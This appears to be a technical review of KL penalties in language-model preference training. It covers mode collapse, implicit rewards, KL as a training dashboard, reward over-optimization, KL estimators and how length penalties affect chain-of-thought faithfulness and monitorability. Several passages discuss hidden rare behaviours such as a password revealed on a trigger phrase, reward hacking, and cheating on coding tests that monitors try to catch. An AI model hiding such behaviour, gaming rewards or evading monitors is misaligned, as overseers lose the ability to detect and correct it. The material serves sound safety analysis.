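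Xiao and colleagues then looked for a regularizer R(π) whose optimum is exactly the reward model's distribution, e^(r(y)) divided by its sum over all responses. Setting the slope of the objective to zero at that distribution leads to a differential equation:

πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0

Its solution is R = −log π, plus terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π over the model's responses is the entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. In the example, a model that maximizes reward plus entropy chooses A exactly 70% of the time, regardless of the reference model.

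Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy term failed badly in real language models. The fine-tuned OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty, and one response from Llama-2-7B consisted of the word "thank" over and over. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the reward model may score them unreliably. An entropy term encourages the model to spread probability over these strings, while the KL penalty keeps it close to a reference model that gives them little probability.

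The fix was to use the entropy term only for responses whose probability under the reference model is at least α, and the KL term for the rest. Xiao and colleagues tested this on a public dataset of human preferences. For each test prompt, they sampled two responses, calculated the preference split between the responses under the language model and under the reward model, and measured the KL divergence between the two splits, which is zero when they match perfectly.

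| Model | β | KL penalty | Best conditional matching | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 30% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 41% |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 24% |

The mismatch fell in every case but stayed large. With natural logarithms, a model scores 1.57 if it puts all its probability on a response that the reward model prefers only 21% of the time. In the second row, perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6 and the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so the outputs became less diverse on that measure, although the method was meant to preserve minority views. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model concentrated on responses above the α cutoff.

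Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but loosen its link to diversity. A KL penalty is a cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives responses that the reference model finds unlikely, minus the entropy. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two parts separate strengths, β for the cross-entropy and α for the entropy (a different α from the cutoff above). The best policy becomes

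π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) p(y)^(1/α)

where p(y) is the share of people who prefer y. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the model in the example answers A 67% of the time. This is close to 70% because the small exponent β/α mutes the reference model's preference for B.

In tests on versions of Mistral-7B, the method produced more varied text than a standard model sampled at a higher temperature (a setting that makes each token more random), with less loss of quality. When asked for stories about a doctor, the standard model often reused the same name. But the best results came from values of α between the standard setting and 1. Slocum and colleagues suspect that noise in the data is one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of their datasets, and much of that disagreement may have been random error. If so, exaggerating the majority preference would remove some of the noise, as a majority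 vote does.

### Does the penalty cause mode collapse?

Mode collapse means that a model gives only one or a few of many good answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that a KL penalty prevents it, while GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue nearly the opposite. The two results are compatible because they test different things. The proof correctly shows that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero, but that probability could be one in a million. GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether all the good answers have a high probability, and show that under common settings the best policy itself often fails this test, so more computing power or better optimization wouldn't help.

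Their argument starts from the ratio between two answers, in which Z cancels:

log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

If the reference model assigns two answers equal probability, a reward difference of 0.1 with β = 0.001 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, as when every correct solution to a math problem earns 1, the reward doesn't change the solutions' relative likelihood. A correct solution that was 15 times as likely as another before training is still 15 times as likely afterward, whatever the value of β. Lowering β therefore doesn't make a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common one, even though it is the obvious way to reduce the reference model's influence.

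The usual KL penalty averages over the trained model's responses, while the forward KL averages over the reference model's. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy under the forward KL can still concentrate on one answer, although the forward KL is commonly suggested because it is supposed to spread probability more widely. In the 70% example, the best policy under the forward KL gives A 40% of the time with β = 1 and 91% with β = 0.1. These results are less extreme than those under the usual penalty, but the first is too low and the second too high.

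A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β and several seeds, all but one of the standard runs ended up writing a single number, usually 1, which the original model already favored. The ratio formula doesn't fully explain this collapse, because with equal rewards it predicts that the trained model will keep the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, something in the training process added to the collapse.

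*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward pushes a model toward mode collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes this. That seems the better description of cause and effect, since raising β always moves the best policy toward the reference model. But a β high enough to protect minority answers also preserves the reference model's own bias. The later conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is more careful than its title and attributes the concentrated targets to the combination of the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty.

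GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adjusts the reward of every response above a quality threshold to cancel the reference model's preferences among them. In the number task, many runs then produced 1s and 2s about equally often. When they trained a small chat model on creative prompts, MARA beat two standard methods on a separate reward model and on most measures of diversity. It does not reproduce human opinion, though, because it makes all sufficiently good answers equally likely. In the example, each objective leads to a different answer about A:

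| Training objective | Share of answers that are A |
|---|---|
| Reward with KL penalty, β = 1 | 37% |
| Reward with KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 99.9% |
| Reward with forward KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 91% |
| Preference matching | 70% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 67% |
| MARA, both answers above the threshold | 50% |

### Is 70% the right target?

Matching the spread of opinion is only one possible goal. If 70% of raters choose the correct answer to a sum, a model that gives it 99.9% of the time is better than one that matches them. Xiao and colleagues accept this and want matching only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste. Slocum and colleagues' math results also support this point. Standard training did best on easy and medium problems, while extra diversity helped on hard ones when the model had many attempts. On the hardest school-level problems, their diversity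 method needed 84 attempts to match the standard model's performance with 128.

Korbak and colleagues reply that even when one answer is best, the rest of the distribution is useful because it can show how uncertain the model is. Standard preference training damages this information too. In Slocum and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence predicted whether its answers were correct less reliably after training than before.

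A developer might therefore have good reasons to want 99.9%. The figure would then reflect that choice as well as the raters' views, so reporting it as the share of people who prefer A would be misleading.

### Reading preferences from answer frequencies

Suppose an auditor asks the trained model the same question 1,000 times and gets A 999 times. The sampling error is tiny, but the result could come from either a 70% majority of raters with β = 0.1 or near-unanimity with β = 1. If a developer lowers β between two versions of a model, its answers will become more one-sided even if no rater has changed their mind. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion, but that alone doesn't show that the raters were nearly unanimous.

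An auditor who has the reference model and knows β can undo the distortion. The reward difference is β times the change in the log-odds of A. If the trained model chooses A 999 times out of 1,000, with β at 0.1 and reference odds of 0.25, the difference is 0.1 × (log 999 − log 0.25), or 0.83, which implies that about 70% of people prefer A. The correction assumes that training reached its optimum and that the reward model was right about people. It also requires summing the probability of each answer over all its wordings, which is easy for a multiple-choice letter but hard for an essay. Outsiders can't make the correction for models whose β and reference model are unpublished.

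### The implicit reward

The same rearrangement works for any response:

r(y) = β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this equation to train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The first term on the right is called the implicit reward. Researchers also use it as a measurement, and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes how it can score whole responses or single steps of reasoning.

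Z differs from prompt to prompt, so implicit rewards can rank responses to the same prompt but not to different ones. Their size also depends on β. Leaving out the reference model is more dangerous because it can reverse the ranking. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a method for testing reward models, sets π_ref to 1 when the reference model is unavailable. In the β = 1 example, the full formula gives A an advantage of 0.85. Without the reference model, the score is the log of the trained model's probability, and A trails B by 0.54. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the reward favors B, the answer most people rejected.

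Even with the right reference model and β, the implicit reward equals the true one only if the language model can represent π*. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model has one parameter, θ, and assigns the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can't make the first more likely without making the second less likely. If most of the data compares the first response with the third, training raises θ because the first is better. The implicit reward then ranks the second response last, although it is the best of the three. Unlimited error-free comparisons wouldn't help unless the mix of response pairs changed. A real language model is far more flexible, but it has far more possible responses than parameters, so some misfit is likely,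 though how often it reverses a ranking would have to be measured.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested how well such rankings hold up when responses are reworded. They trained four small language models, each as both an implicit and an explicit reward model, to favor responses that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. An explicit reward model computes its score from the language model's internal activations. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Training raises an implicit reward by making particular tokens more probable, which can lower the score of a response that makes the same point in other words.

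That test used only eight hand-written responses, so 2% is not a typical accuracy. In larger tests with six models of up to 8 billion parameters, implicit rewards were again less reliable than explicit ones on paraphrased and translated responses. They did at least as well as explicit rewards when the subject changed, for example from general chat to math or code. A low implicit reward may therefore mean that raters would dislike what a response says, or only that the response uses unfamiliar words. Scoring several paraphrases of the response can help tell these two cases apart.

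## Does the KL number show how far training has changed a model?

Developers also use the KL divergence from the reference model as a measurement. During reinforcement learning, they usually track it alongside the average reward, and *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) calls these two curves the standard training dashboard. They read a high KL as a sign that training has optimized heavily against the reward model, and a low KL as a sign that the model is still close to one they know. A reward model learns from comparisons between ordinary responses, so its scores should be most reliable for responses that the reference model might have written.

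Pinsker's inequality, a standard theorem, partly supports this reading. If the average KL is K nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), the frequency of any behavior can have changed by at most √(K/2). An average of 0.02 nats therefore limits the change to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so the theorem allows any change. The theorem also covers only how often a behavior occurs, and a small change in frequency can matter a great deal.

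The KL number can be even less informative when developers adjust the penalty weight β during training to hold the KL near a target, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes they often do. A flat KL curve from such a run shows that the adjustment works, but almost nothing about what the model has learned.

### How an average hides a rare change

Suppose training makes a model always reveal a password when it sees a certain phrase that appears in one prompt in a thousand. If the reference model gives that response with a probability of one in a million, the KL on those prompts is log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. If nothing else changes, the average over all prompts rises by only 0.014 nats. Now suppose training instead moves a model from an even split between "Sure" and "Certainly" to using "Sure" 90% of the time, on every prompt. The average KL is then 0.37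 nats, about 27 times as much.

Making the response much less likely under the reference model raises the average KL only a little more. If the reference probability is one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the average rises by 0.028 nats instead of 0.014. This is because KL grows only with the logarithm of how unlikely the response was, but in direct proportion to how often it now occurs. If the model gives the one-in-a-million response 0.1% of the time on every prompt, the average rises by only about 0.006 nats. When only some prompts are affected, a batch of 256 random prompts has a 77% chance of containing none of them, which leaves the KL estimate unchanged.

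Harmless drift can also mask a new behavior that is much more common. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) simulates a model whose outputs are numbers from a bell curve. A new behavior adds a second bell curve, six standard deviations away, that supplies 5% of the outputs. When the main curve drifts by only 0.3 standard deviations, the new behavior raises the KL from 0.04 to 0.75, which is easy to notice. When the main curve drifts by two standard deviations, the new behavior raises the KL from 2.0 to 2.6. A harmless drift of 2.3 standard deviations would also give 2.6, so you can't tell from the KL alone whether the model has the new behavior.

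### Reward over-optimization

The best-known evidence for using KL as a gauge comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which measured how real quality changes as KL grows. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels, optimized language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

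They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n they calculated the KL as log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 10 nats for n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL, they found that the gold reward followed these curves:

Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

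α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the penalty strength. The proxy reward kept rising roughly linearly with d, while the gold reward rose, leveled off and then fell. The formulas put the gold reward's peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization. That paper used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality.

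For a fixed method and reward model, then, KL is a useful guide to how much optimization has occurred. But reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n to improve the gold reward, and also far more to reduce it. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare methods. They also point out that a very small, well-targeted change could alter a model's behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

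At any given KL, models trained with a KL penalty had a higher proxy reward than models trained without one, but the same gold reward. The penalty only made the gold reward settle earlier, much as stopping training early would have done. Someone who saw only the proxy reward and the KL would prefer the penalized run, although its responses are no better. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

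Nothing on the dashboard marks the point where the gold reward turns down, and that point moves with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true gain:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A larger K lets the model be more selective, but the comparisons contain limited information about which responses are best. Once K passes roughly log(pM), increasing it brings no real gain, and the model may exploit the reward model's errors.

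They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold reward grew with √(log M), which explained 97% to 99% of its variation when the labels were noise-free. With noisy labels, the fit was slightly worse and log M did about as well. Ignoring p and the constants, 500 times as much data only doubles the KL that the reward model can support, from about 6 nats to 13. A KL limit copied from a project with more data could therefore be too loose. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, so they don't show that the law holds for reinforcement learning.

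A high KL isn't always harmful either. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. Training without a KL penalty led to reward hacking with the ordinary reward model but not with the fine-tuned one.

### Large rewards at almost no KL

Kwa and colleagues asked whether a low KL guarantees anything about a model trained on a flawed reward. They treat the reward as true utility plus an error, and the answer depends on how often the error is extreme. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. For a heavy-tailed reward, Kwa and colleagues proved that some model has an average reward as high as you like and a KL as close to zero as you like. They construct it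 as follows:

1. Pick a very high reward, t.
2. Raise the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t, for some constant c, and scale the other responses down slightly.
3. Each of those responses scores more than t, so together they add more than c to the average reward, whatever t is.
4. The KL is about (c/t) × log[(c/t)/F(t)], where F(t) is the reference model's probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, log[1/F(t)] grows more slowly than t, so the KL falls toward zero as t rises.

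The table works this out for c = 10, with a power-law tail, F(t) = 1/t³, and an exponential one, F(t) = e^(−t):

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL, power-law tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

In every row, the extreme responses add at least 10 to the average reward. With the power-law tail, the model in the last row gets this gain from one response in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the reference model. If the high scores come from errors in the reward, the model's true utility has barely changed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The problem doesn't show in the KL, but reading the highest-scoring responses would probably reveal it.

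The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that, under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and KL are more likely to grow together. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed value. Once a few hacked responses account for most of the reward, making them more extreme raises the reward further, and the model can offset the extra KL by letting its other responses get worse.

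Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous. If the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true utility without limit. This result requires independence. For example, if errors averaged zero at every level of quality but occurred only among middling responses, the very highest scores would go mostly to middling responses whose errors happened to raise their scores.

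To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. When one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat, the rewards were roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. Its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. The team also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. The best one scored only about 1.9 above Llama's average, and Llama gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. Using it 1% of the time would add about 0.02 to the average reward at a KL of 13.35 nats, which makes it a very inefficient way to exploit the reward.

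Kwa and colleagues suspect that the gold reward fell in the 2022 experiments because error and utility were not independent. Features that a reward model overrates may also make a response worse. They conclude that KL regularization alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence of order a > 1:

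D(P‖Q) = log[Σ P(y)^a Q(y)^(1−a)] / (a − 1)

Raising probabilities to a power makes large increases count for more. For the one-in-a-million response that now occurs 0.1% of the time on every prompt, the order-2 divergence is 0.69, compared with 0.006 for KL. Zhang and colleagues proved that a limit on this divergence also limits the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. Open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the researchers artificially made the tails heavier in their tests on a small Qwen model. In these tests, higher orders kept the proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement than KL did.

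Switching to Rényi divergence doesn't help with the original example, however. When a response becomes certain on a single prompt, the Rényi divergence on that prompt is 13.8 at every order, the same as the KL, and averaging over a thousand prompts again reduces it to 0.014. Limiting the divergence on each prompt separately would catch the change, but only if the affected prompt is checked.

Another remedy is to bound the reward, which rules out heavy tails. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) does this by using as the reward the estimated probability that people would prefer a response to a reference response. Kwa and colleagues caution that bounding can backfire when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent with bounded rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

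### Estimating KL from samples

So far the KL has been exact, but the number on the dashboard is an estimate. Training code takes tokens that the model produced and computes r, the reference model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. It then averages one of three formulas, which Schulman (2020) discussed in *Approximating KL Divergence*:

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½(log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

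The average of k1 is the KL by definition. But k1 can vary a lot between samples, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that the estimate can be negative, which a true KL never is. Neither k2 nor k3 can be negative. The average of k2 usually differs from the KL, but the average of k3 equals it because r − 1 averages zero over the model's own tokens. According to PyTorch's documentation for its k3 function, the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens came from the model whose probabilities it uses. Tokens from an older copy of the model don't meet this condition.

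A KL estimate can have the correct value but the wrong gradient, the slope that training follows. When the model's probabilities change, the average penalty changes because each token's estimate changes and because the model produces each token more or less often. Adding the estimate to the training loss and differentiating it captures only the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward as a fixed number captures only the second.

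The earlier two-answer example, in which training raises the share of A from 50% to 90%, shows how much this matters. The slopes show how the penalty appears to change as the log-odds of A rise:

| | Value at A | Value at B | Average | Slope, in loss | Slope, in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.20 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
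| True KL | | | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When k1 is used as a loss, its average effect is zero, so the penalty only adds noise. k2 is a biased estimator, but as a loss it gives exactly the right slope. k3 as a loss gives the slope of the forward KL instead. When k3 is used in the reward, it moves the model in the wrong direction. The penalty is 2.39 for answer B and only 0.14 for answer A, so training makes B even rarer, although the model already gives B less often than the reference model does.

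*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports such mistakes in several open-source projects and papers. Using k3 as a loss is standard in GRPO, a popular method for training models to reason. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2, so both the value and the gradient are correct as long as the model trains on its own fresh responses.

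To measure the practical effect, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems for *A Comedy of Estimators*, with k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss and penalty strengths from 0.05 to 1. With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every strength. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at some strengths, and the stable Qwen runs performed much like runs with no penalty. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. At a strength of 0.05, Qwen scored on average 6% higher on math tests with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, and 19% higher on college science questions, which were outside the training subject. Llama scored 16% higher on math and 4% higher on science in the same comparison.

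Shah and colleagues left out k2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested all three as losses on diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one, and reported that only k2 was robust. With k1, the estimated KL fell far below zero while the model drifted without restraint, so the low estimate did not mean that the model had changed little.

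So a published β isn't enough to determine what penalty a model received. Depending on one line of code, two runs with the same β can have the intended penalty, a different one or none at all. An auditor who uses β to infer the raters' preferences from a model's answers needs to know which penalty was applied.

### What KL does predict

Fine-tuning often makes a model worse at things it could do before, which researchers call forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the KL between the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly intact. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers, reached similar scores on the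 new task but caused much more forgetting.

They studied the cause in a small image classifier trained to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognize clothing. They fine-tuned it on the digits and measured how much worse it became at clothing. A curve based on forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the usual KL explained 93%. Measures of change in the weights or activations explained between 34% and 58%. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the KL caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the distance matters more than the training method. In the language models, forward KL explained 71% of the variation.

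*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across models, methods and datasets. It estimated each KL from 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the correlation. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why KL on a new task should predict forgetting of old ones, or whether it still does in the largest models.

These results are consistent with the rare-behavior example. Forgetting here means a drop in average accuracy on broad benchmarks, and KL is also an average over prompts, so it makes sense that one predicts the other. A behavior that appears on one prompt in a thousand would hardly affect either. Forward KL is the better predictor of forgetting, but it is worse at detecting new behavior because it averages over responses that the reference model already gave. In the bell-curve simulation with the larger drift, the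 new behavior raised forward KL only from 2.00 to 2.05.

### Training without a KL term

Many developers now leave the KL term out when they train models to reason. Shah and colleagues cite papers that argue for this, including *DAPO* and *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (both 2025). In such training, a program often checks the final answer, so the penalty is not needed to keep the model from exploiting errors in a learned reward model, though the model may still learn to exploit a faulty checker. A penalty can also limit how much the model improves. In Shah and colleagues' two stable arrangements, weaker penalties gave better math scores. The term was more useful when the responses came from copies of the model that were several updates old, because it stabilized otherwise unstable runs.

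A model trained without a KL term can stay close to the original. Shenfeld and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning and no KL term, and these stayed closer to the original than the supervised models did. Reinforcement learning samples from the model itself, so each update mostly shifts probability among responses the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards ends at whichever fully correct model has the lowest KL from the starting point.

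Dropping the KL penalty can also mean losing the KL measurement, because the training code no longer needs to run the reference model. Developers can still compute the KL afterward by running the trained and reference models on a sample of saved responses. This figure is in one way more informative than one from penalized training, because no penalty was holding it down.

The KL number also depends on which reference model it is measured against. Some developers regularly replace the reference with the current model, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a moving average of the model's recent versions. The reported KL then covers only recent changes and can stay low even if the model has changed a lot since training began. In analyzing repeated rounds of training, Gao and colleagues assumed that the square root of KL adds up from one round to the next. On that assumption, ten rounds that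 each end at 1 nat leave the model 100 nats from where it started.

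## Do length penalties make written reasoning worse evidence?

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each one takes computation. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) point out that the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, and that even a large company might have to run such a model at a loss to match a competitor. A lot of the text is also padding. When they asked one model for 1 + 1, it wrote more than a page about apples, Roman numerals and Euclid before answering 2. After training with a length penalty, it answered in a few short sentences.

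Length penalties may make a model harder to oversee. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), list them among the reasons a model's chain of thought may become less useful to monitors over time. In their tests at OpenAI, longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. But those tests compared different models and different settings for how much a trained model reasons, so they don't show what happens when training teaches a model to write less.

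A length penalty changes the model, as a KL penalty does, and it could make written reasoning either worse or better evidence. It rewards the model for dropping words that don't help it reach the right answer, such as "I'll pick B because the user seems to want it." But the model may drop repetition and rechecking first, which would make the real reasons easier to find.

### How developers penalize length

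Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared three designs in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*. In the formulas below, |y| is the length of response y in tokens, and correct(y) is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

A hard budget cuts every response off after L tokens and then checks the answer:

reward = correct(first L tokens of y)

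A target length appears in the prompt, for example as "Think for 1,000 tokens", and the model loses reward for missing the target b in either direction:

reward = correct(y) − α × |b − |y||

A group comparison samples several responses to the same problem and rewards the shorter ones:

reward = correct(y) + β × s, where s = 0.5 − (|y| − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

For a wrong response, a positive s counts as zero, so the model gets no bonus for being wrong quickly.

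Arora and Zanette's own design also compares responses to the same problem, but only the correct ones:

reward = correct(y) × [1 − α × σ((|y| − mean) / standard deviation)]

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so a correct response always earns more than a wrong one, however long it is. The table gives the rewards for four responses to one problem, with L = 1,200, b = 1,000 and α = 0.0005 for the target, β = 0.5 for the group comparison, and α = 0.4 for the last design:

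| Response | Hard budget | Target | Group comparison | Arora and Zanette's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Correct, 1,500 tokens | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The hard budget gives a model no reason to cut a response from 1,000 tokens to 500, whereas the last two designs always give it one. Their rewards stay the same if you divide every length in the table by ten, so the pressure to shorten continues however short the responses have become. Under the target design with these settings, a correct response that misses the target by more than 2,000 tokens earns less than a wrong one of the requested length.

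The strength of a length penalty, α, can also be misleading, because GRPO and similar methods often divide rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. Arora and Zanette show that if all the responses in a group are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, the shortest one gets a score of √3 whatever α is. A small penalty then favors short responses as strongly as a large one, and in their test, accuracy fell sharply.

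Some developers may be unintentionally training models to give shorter responses. Responses also got shorter in training with α = 0. According to later tests, this happened because the software divided each response's training loss by its length, which favors short correct answers. With this software, a 7-billion-parameter model's responses shortened by an average of 15% across three math benchmarks, compared with under 1% after a fix.

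A carefully used penalty reduces accuracy only slightly. With α = 0.1, the same model's responses to a standard set of math problems shrank by 30%, from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, while its accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Responses to easy problems shorten the most. With α = 0.2, responses to grade-school problems were 77% shorter than after training without the penalty, compared with 22% for competition problems.

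### Two ways to test written reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Nobody can observe that directly in a large model, so researchers measure something related in its behavior. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a measure that other researchers had developed, based on how much the text helps someone predict the model's other answers:

1. Give the model a question, such as whether a patient with a certain medical record has diabetes.
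2. Show three other language models the question and the answer, and have them predict the first model's answer about a similar patient.
3. Repeat the prediction with the chain of thought included.
4. Divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible.

For Olmo3-7B, an open reasoning model, the predictors were right 64.2% of the time without the chain of thought and 77.9% with it. They gained 13.7 of a possible 35.8 points, so the faithfulness score is 38.4%.

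A perfect score is usually impossible because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. If a model answers yes on 60% of its attempts at a question, nobody can predict a single attempt correctly more than 60% of the time. The team therefore sampled ten answers to each question and measured the share that matched the most common one, which they call the model's consistency. This is the score an ideal predictor would get by always guessing the most common answer.

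Monitorability is the narrower property of whether a reader of the text can detect one particular thing about the model's behavior. Guan and colleagues say it doesn't require faithfulness and that it also depends on the reader. A faithful chain of thought in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* likewise says the tests are meant to assess both the agents and their monitors.

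Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test. The first changes the prompt and checks whether the monitor can detect that the change affected the answer. The second uses math and physics problems with only a few known routes to the solution, and checks whether the text shows the model taking one of them. The third uses situations where the outcome reveals what the model did. For example, if the model's code passes the tests for an impossible coding task, the model must have cheated, and the researchers check whether the monitor detected the cheating.

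Lewis-Lim and colleagues used the first kind, which makes it impossible to tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model picks answer D on 25% of its attempts without a hint, and on 85% when the prompt says that a professor favors D. Some of those answers would have been D anyway, but the hint must be responsible for at least 60 of the 85 points, or 71% of the D answers. A monitor gets the full sensitivity score if it attributes at least 71% of the D answers to the hint, and about half the score if it attributes 35%.

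That standard is lenient. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses among four options, the hint causes 94% of the D answers, and a monitor could get full marks while missing a quarter of those hint-caused answers. The final score, g-mean², multiplies sensitivity by a term for avoiding false alarms. It runs from 0 to 1, and a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

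### Faithfulness fell because answers became less consistent

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition math problems. They tested the models trained with a target length at three targets, which gives five settings per model and 15 in all. The faithfulness tests covered seven datasets on other subjects, such as which bank customers would accept an offer and which group of people a self-driving car should spare. These are the average scores, in percent:

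| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 |
| Hard budget | 29.6 | 29.0 | 38.5 |
| Group comparison | 33.1 | 23.0 | 29.7 |
| Target of 512 tokens | 30.6 | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| Target of 1,000 tokens | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.3 |
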